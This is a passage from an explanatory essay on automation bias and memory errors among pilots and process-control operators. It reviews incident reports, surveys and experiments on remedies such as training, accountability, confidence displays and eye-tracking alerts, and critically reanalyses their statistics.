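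Better recording would help answer some of these questions. Trimble describes proposals for cockpit cameras that would record the instruments and the crew's activity, partly so that a crew could review an incident during the flight. Such a camera might have let the Kegworth commander finish the review that the radio call interrupted. It could also show investigators exactly what was on a display and roughly where a pilot's head was turned, but they would still have to infer what the pilot perceived.

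### Voluntary reports of memory failures

Most errors never cause an accident, but some of these are reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US system run by NASA. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined 1,299 reports, a random fifth of the airline reports submitted in 2001. They identified memory errors in 105 reports. Pilots made the errors in 75 of these, and maintenance workers or air traffic controllers made them in the rest.

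Seventy-four of the 75 pilot reports concerned prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. The pilots had forgotten an intended action, such as resetting an altimeter or contacting the control tower. The other report concerned retrospective memory, which is remembering information from the past. The crew in that report had recalled another crew's clearance instead of their own.

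Nowinski and colleagues did not find this result surprising, because pilots practise their routine tasks so often that they seldom forget how to do them, and can look up much of what they need to know. Dismukes called the same result "startling" three years later in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*. The result would be important for phantom memory if it meant that pilots hardly ever misremember what happened, but the reports can't establish that.

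Someone who forgets to do something often finds out. In 13 of the 75 reports, crews landed without clearance, usually because they had forgotten to switch their radio from the approach controller to the tower. Most noticed soon after landing, when they went to switch to the ground controller and found the radio still on the approach frequency. By contrast, a pilot who falsely remembers a high engine temperature may never see anything that contradicts her memory, in which case she won't know there is an error to report. If she files a report about the engine, she may include the false temperature as fact.

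A simple calculation shows how much this could affect the totals:

Reports = errors made × share that pilots discover × share of discovered errors that they report

Suppose pilots discovered half of their forgotten intentions but only 1% of their false memories, and reported every error they discovered. Then 148 forgotten intentions would produce 74 reports, and 100 false memories would produce one. Forgotten intentions would outnumber false memories by 74 to 1 in the reports but only by about 1.5 to 1 in the cockpit. These discovery rates are invented, and the real cockpit ratio could be much higher or lower, but a larger sample of reports would not reveal it.

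The two kinds of memory are also hard to separate. Nowinski and colleagues suggest that a crew without a landing clearance may confuse the current approach with the many earlier ones on which it had received clearance by that point. A pilot who does this has a false memory, which is one reason she does not call the tower. This false memory would be much like a phantom cue, because an expected event that didn't occur seems to have occurred. Yet the report would count as a forgotten intention, because the missing call is what came to light.

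Pilots may also choose not to report errors they do discover. Dismukes and colleagues note that pilots may be more likely to report an error that a controller could see, such as flying at the wrong altitude, than one that nobody outside the cockpit would notice, such as skipping a checklist item. Their own review covered 107 reports in which pilots neglected one task while attending to another. In 69% of these, the neglected task was monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot.

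Crews mentioned conversation or other communication as a distraction in 68 of the 107 reports. This resembles Eastern 401, where the crew discussed the light throughout the descent. This count does not establish that talking makes pilots more likely to miss something, because pilots also talk on flights where nothing goes wrong. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how often pilots make errors while talking and while silent.

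Dismukes describes an experiment in which people answered blocks of test questions and had to remember to return to any block that the computer interrupted. They remembered 48% of the time when the interruption was abrupt and 65% of the time when a four-second pause came before the new questions. The participants weren't flying, but the experiment supports the idea that a sudden interruption gives people too little time to form a clear intention to resume what they were doing.

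The written reports are still valuable for their detail. Several describe how a particular combination of events led an experienced crew to forget something it did on every flight. One crew missed a turn because it had flown the usual route three or four times a week and forgot that a controller had changed the plan. An experiment could not easily reproduce a habit built over months of flying the same route.

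### What pilots say about checking modes

Surveys can reach pilots who have not had an accident or filed a report. Hemant Bhana (AeroSafety World, 2010) surveyed roughly 275 pilots at one large US airline about how often they deliberately checked their automation. Bhana wrote the questions after reviewing more than 560 incident reports, including some in which pilots missed a mode change while reprogramming the flight computer. The table shows the answers to four questions about modes.

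| Situation | Said they check 86–100% of the time | Said they check 45% of the time or less |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or ending a climb or descent, or similar manoeuvres | 76% | 1% |
| Reprogramming for a new lateral route | 62% | 8% |
| Reprogramming after a runway change or similar event | 54% | 14% |
| After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin | 20% | 38% |

If the answers are accurate, pilots check the modes least often after an interruption, when they may have missed something. Bhana suggests that the airline's manual explains the pattern, because it told pilots in bold type to be aware of the modes during all phases of flight but gave very little guidance about checking them after an interruption. Pilots may have followed the manual in the cockpit, as Bhana concludes, or they may have recalled it when answering and said what a good pilot should say.

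The survey was anonymous, which would have made it easier for pilots to admit poor habits. But it asked how often they deliberately checked the mode, not how often they failed to notice a change. They could hardly have answered the second question, since they couldn't count changes they never noticed. The examples of missed changes came from incident reports Bhana had reviewed, so the survey gives no rate for them.

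A pilot who checks may still leave a wrong mode active, as nine did in the Boeing 747 simulator experiment. All nine might truthfully have told Bhana that they always check.

Bhana gives the survey a margin of error of 5.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin covers only the chance error from randomly sampling the airline's roughly 6,000 pilots. It doesn't account for error if careful pilots were more willing to answer, or if pilots overestimated how often they check. A researcher could test for overestimation by having pilots fly a simulator with an eye tracker, asking them the same questions right afterward, and comparing each pilot's estimate with the recording.

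## Experiments on reducing these errors

Researchers have tried to reduce automation errors by adding a second person, changing the training, holding people accountable and redesigning the displays. Their results also provide evidence about where the errors arise. If people follow bad advice because they never look at the contrary readings, anything that makes them look should help. If they look at the readings without noticing what they show, they need a reason to think about them. If they see the contradiction and discount it, they need better information about when to trust the automation.

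### A second person and a prompt to verify

Skitka's experiment tested several remedies at once on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties. For half the pairs and half the students working alone, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the automated aid.

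Neither the partner nor the prompt significantly affected omission or commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusion about partners in their journal article on the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two partners watched independently and each missed events at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An experiment of this size would probably have detected such a large benefit.

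The multiplication problems may have taken up too much of the partner's attention, or each student may have left the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as they did alone. Nobody recorded where the students in the pairs looked, so either explanation is possible.

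The parallel experiment with professional pilots is weaker evidence on whether a second pilot reduces errors. Skitka notes that it included only two-person crews and no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. It showed that having a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, though it may still reduce it. Mosier and colleagues also tried training and display prompts with these crews, and neither had an effect.

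The prompt may have failed because it appeared with both correct and incorrect directives. It reminded students that they could check, but did not indicate when a check would reveal a mistake.

### Teaching people about the errors

Skitka also varied the instructions. One group was told it could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second was told it must check every directive. A third group was given the same instructions as the second, plus an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

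| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Skitka concluded that the explanation reduced commission errors and that the order alone did not. To isolate the effect of the explanation, one has to compare the second and third groups, since both received the order. If each group contained 32 pairs or individuals, the standard error of the difference between them is:

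√(2.12²/32 + 1.72²/32) = 0.48

The difference of 0.72 is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in seven. The difference of 1.25 between the first and third groups is three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Skitka reports both differences as reliable, but the published averages and standard deviations clearly support only the larger one. The order and the explanation together probably helped these students. It is less certain that the explanation alone produced the improvement.

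The NASA report, which gives the averages, and the journal article both say that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so a 1998 conference abstract that says it reduced omission errors instead is probably mistaken.

It makes sense that training would help more with wrong directives, because a directive prompts a trained student to check. When the aid misses an event, she gets no prompt, so she has to keep scanning the gauges for the whole session. The third group had learned that they should do this, but knowing it did not measurably improve their performance.

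Even the third group followed 43% of the wrong directives. Their responses don't show whether they looked at the gauges more often, read them more carefully or gave them more weight. In 2000 Skitka told Aviation Today that the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training, but conceded there were no quick and easy answers. The suggestion was reasonable given the students' results, but the professional crews' results give less reason to expect it to help much.

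### Holding people accountable

People who expect to answer for their decisions may check more carefully. The same researchers tested this in another experiment with 181 students. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not.

However, varying accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots in the false engine fire experiment. Mosier and colleagues found only an after-the-fact association, in which pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They had reported the same association among students in 1996.

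This association does not show that feeling accountable improves checking. A conscientious pilot may both feel more responsible and check more, whatever an experimenter tells her. Pilots may also have judged their own sense of responsibility partly by how well they had just performed. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, their passengers and the regulator, so an experimenter may be able to add little to their sense of accountability, whereas students in a laboratory start with much less at stake.

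In a later experiment, 52 students used an automated aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated task. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not accountable. Accountable students may have double-checked more of the aid's advice or become more willing to overrule it, but a count of identification errors can't distinguish between these explanations.

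### Letting people see the automation fail

The second Berlin experiment gives clearer evidence about checking. Half of its 88 participants saw the aid fail at the start. All 88 knew that it could fail, so the two halves differed in experience rather than in what the researchers had told them.

| | Had not seen the aid fail | Had seen the aid fail once |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened while the aid was right | 92.0% | 97.4% |
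| Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis, both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The percentages for readings opened come only from the people who worked through the longer session. If experience of failure made no difference, the 11 errors would still split at least this unevenly about one time in 20, so the benefit is plausible but not certain. Both people who erred after seeing an early failure had since received 20 correct diagnoses. The protection may therefore fade, but two people are too few to tell.

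Manzey and colleagues found that participants' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its original level. Participants kept opening nearly all the readings needed to check the aid the whole time, so a person who says she trusts the aid again may still be checking it thoroughly.

Seeing the aid fail made people check more of the necessary readings. The group that had not seen a failure left 8% of them unopened, about three times the share in the other group. This difference might account for most of the difference in errors. The group that had seen a failure did not spend reliably longer verifying diagnoses, so there is no sign that its members also read each value more carefully.

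The questionnaire at the end of the session could have provided better evidence of awareness, but Manzey and colleagues do not say how many of the four people who apparently looked without seeing had experienced an earlier failure. At least two must not have, because the group that had experienced one made only two errors in all. Even if none of the four had, the numbers would be too small to establish that experiencing a failure prevents looking without seeing.

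The benefit also depends on which kind of failure people experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on a similar simulation. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when something broke and to diagnose the fault. During training, it missed two of ten faults for about half of the students, and the researchers made sure that they noticed. The others used an aid that worked perfectly, but the researchers told them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it.

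In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Only heard that the aid might fail | Had seen it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

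Students who had seen missed alarms in training watched the system more closely between alarms and were far more likely to catch the first fault the alarm missed. The other students, who had only been warned about missed alarms, had almost caught up by the second such fault. They had apparently learned more from a single missed alarm during the session than from the warning.

But the experience did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then every student had seen the aid miss at least two faults, so this last comparison no longer tested the effect of having experienced missed alarms at all. The high overall rate still supports the main conclusion, since two or more missed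 alarms had not made most students suspicious of the diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment that found the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. People seem to learn that one function is unreliable rather than to distrust the whole machine. This may be sensible, since a poor diagnostic program doesn't imply a poor alarm, but it also means that practice with one kind of failure leaves people unprepared for another.

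For a false engine fire message, the relevant experience would be an earlier false message rather than a real fire that the system failed to detect. An instructor could easily produce false messages in a simulator. However, pilots who see many more of them in training than in service might learn to delay responding to real fires. An experiment on such training would have to measure responses to real fires as well as to false messages.

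Experiencing failures is also unlikely to help everyone who looks at a reading without taking it in. In the missed-alarm experiment, about 20% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Bahner and colleagues treat these errors as a problem of decision making, but the experiment had no recall test, so these students could equally have opened the readings and taken nothing in.

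### Showing how confident the automation is

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time cannot tell which 10% of its advice is wrong. Displaying the aid's confidence in each judgment could help her decide when to check the advice and how much weight to give it.

In a 2001 study, Sarter and Schroeder tested aids meant to help pilots deal with ice on the wings or tailplane, two conditions that call for different responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, correct advice improved the pilots' decisions considerably, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those with no aid. They tended to follow the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the kind of icing.

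McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to detect icing and advise on it. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight.

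Pilots with the confidence display had fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This last result is particularly relevant to cross-checking, because a pilot has to notice how the aircraft is behaving before she can change her response. But pilots without the display might notice equally well and be less willing to abandon the aid's advice. So the experiment is good evidence that the display improved how pilots used the advice, but weaker evidence that it improved what they noticed.

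Displaying an aid's confidence can help only if that confidence falls when the aid is wrong. If an engine fire detector showed higher confidence when both of its heat-sensing loops signaled a fire, a bleed air leak could still cause a false message with high confidence. A pilot who relied on that number would have even less reason to check the exhaust temperature.

### Alerts triggered by where people look

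Another approach is to track people's eyes and alert them only to what they have missed. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this in a simulated command centre with 25 volunteers, mostly students in military training. Each participant supervised three simulated drones that searched for missiles along a convoy's route, and could stop the convoy, reroute it or reassign the drones. Twice in each run, the researchers took the participant away to do another task.

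The system displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only if a participant did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. Everyone completed one run with these cues and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes the participant reported.

On average, participants scored higher with the cues, but the benefit depended on the order of the runs. Those who did the run without cues first scored much higher in their second run, while those who had the cues first scored about the same in both.

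Practice could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the cues raise a score by *c* points and practice raises the second score by *p* points. The difference between the run with cues and the run without them is then:

Cues second: *c* + *p*

Cues first: *c* − *p*

The second group had the cues only in its first run, so if the cues did nothing, practice should have raised its scores in the second run. Its scores were about equal in both runs, which suggests that the cues helped roughly as much as practice did. This assumes that both groups learned equally from their first run, but the second group may have learned better habits from the cues and kept those habits when the cues disappeared. Jei and colleagues recommend a further experiment in which each person is tested in only one of the two conditions.

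How the cues helped is less clear. Jei and colleagues report that 88% of participants did not notice them. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that unattended information may have influenced decisions. But the participants were interviewed after both runs, and they may have seen the messages without recognising them as a special feature. One participant described looking at the map after a message about a destroyed drone to see whether the loss was in a critical area, so at least that participant used the message consciously.

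The eye-tracking results do not show that participants looked more overall with the cues. The median participant spent 4.7 seconds looking at the message area with the cues and 6.1 seconds without them, a difference that chance could explain. With the cues, time spent looking at the convoy's health bar fell from 19.0 to 13.2 seconds. Jei and colleagues think participants had less need to watch the bar because the convoy was in less trouble. The cues also did not reliably change how soon participants made their first decision after an interruption.

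This kind of alert addresses only a failure to look, because the system counts a look at the right area as a success. It might have stayed silent for much of the time that one crew in NASA's 2016 experiment kept looking at their falling airspeed. To catch looking without seeing, the system would also have to check whether the crew responded, and sound an alert if the airspeed kept falling after several looks.

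Adding alerts can cause problems. Jei and colleagues cite studies in which conspicuous visual cues annoyed people or worsened their performance. They also describe an experiment by Frame and colleagues in which people identified the important parts of a military scene better when an aid marked only the most relevant items than when it marked every person and vehicle. A cockpit that highlighted every unread gauge after a fire message might therefore make the one informative reading harder to notice.

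### Effects on looking, awareness and phantom reports

The best evidence that people looked at more readings comes from the Berlin experiments, where those who had experienced a failure opened more of the readings relevant to that kind of failure. Pilots who felt accountable also double-checked more, although the feeling may not have been the cause. The training and the confidence display improved decisions, but neither experiment separately measured whether people became more aware of the readings they looked at. No remedy in these trials has clearly been shown to increase that awareness.

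A researcher could use the Berlin questionnaire to test whether a remedy improves awareness. If it does, then among people who opened every necessary reading, those who received the remedy should recall the contradiction more often. One remedy to test is having operators say each value aloud and state whether it fits the diagnosis. This would make it harder to open a reading merely out of routine, though an operator who expected a normal value might still say "normal".

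None of the trials measured whether a remedy changed how often people reported signs that were never there. Phantom memory persisted in the professional crews, but there was no equivalent group of solo pilots, so it is unclear whether having a partner made it less common. The Berlin researchers did not separate the three people who misreported the nitrogen flow by whether they had seen the aid fail. The drone experiment did not test recall.

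A remedy that reduces wrong shutdowns would not necessarily reduce phantom reports. Training that lists the signs of an engine fire could make it easier for pilots to "remember" signs that never appeared. Holding pilots accountable could encourage them to read the gauges carefully, or give them a stronger motive to justify a decision they had already made. To measure a remedy's effect on phantom reports, researchers would have to ask pilots with and without the remedy about indications that were absent. If the remedy halved the 67% rate from the false engine fire experiment, they would need about 35 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.
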